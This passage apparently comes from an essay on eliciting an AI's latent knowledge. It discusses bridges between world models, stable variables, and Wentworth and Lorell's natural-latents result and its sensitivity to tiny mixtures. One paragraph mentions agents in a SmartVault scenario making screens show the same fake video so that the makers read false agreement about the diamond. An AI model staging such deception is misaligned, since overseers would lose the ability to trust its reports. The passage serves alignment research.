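Such theories could also shorten the intended bridge. Suppose a 200-bit rule for finding stable variables finds a thousand of them. Naming one takes another 10 bits, so t is at most 210 bits if the intended bridge is on the list. That is shorter than even the 350-bit bridge in the invented case where the agents already lived in the new model and had an easy target. If the makers need a combination of variables, they must again choose among combinations by length, but a simple average adds little to the length.

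Agents who live in the new model can create stable variables too. If the occupant writes the same mark on two walls, it can be read from either wall alone. The makers' choice of parts also matters. If the parts are two screens in the SmartVault that show the same fake video, they agree about the diamond only because they share that video.

The guarantee also requires the two models to make the same predictions about the chosen parts, but an agent usually replaces a model because the new one predicts differently. Wentworth and Lorell apply their result to scientific theories only where the old theory's predictions were correct. Even near-agreement may not be enough. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), they describe a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated,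 but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2^(−50). About 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view, yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none.

Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix that constructs each latent by resampling every part of the data given the rest. In the channel example, the two agents then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. They later proved a general bound, but it loosens as the number of parts grows. One commenter wondered whether this sensitivity was a fault, since a single decisive experiment can rightly change which concepts a scientist uses.

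Stability is a poor guide to a person's values. The occupant's behaviour in January and in February might each reveal both that she likes a room at 21 degrees and that she is impatient with the heating. Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent determines every other variable that one can recover from each part alone. A natural latent over the two months would therefore contain both her taste and her impatience, without distinguishing between them.
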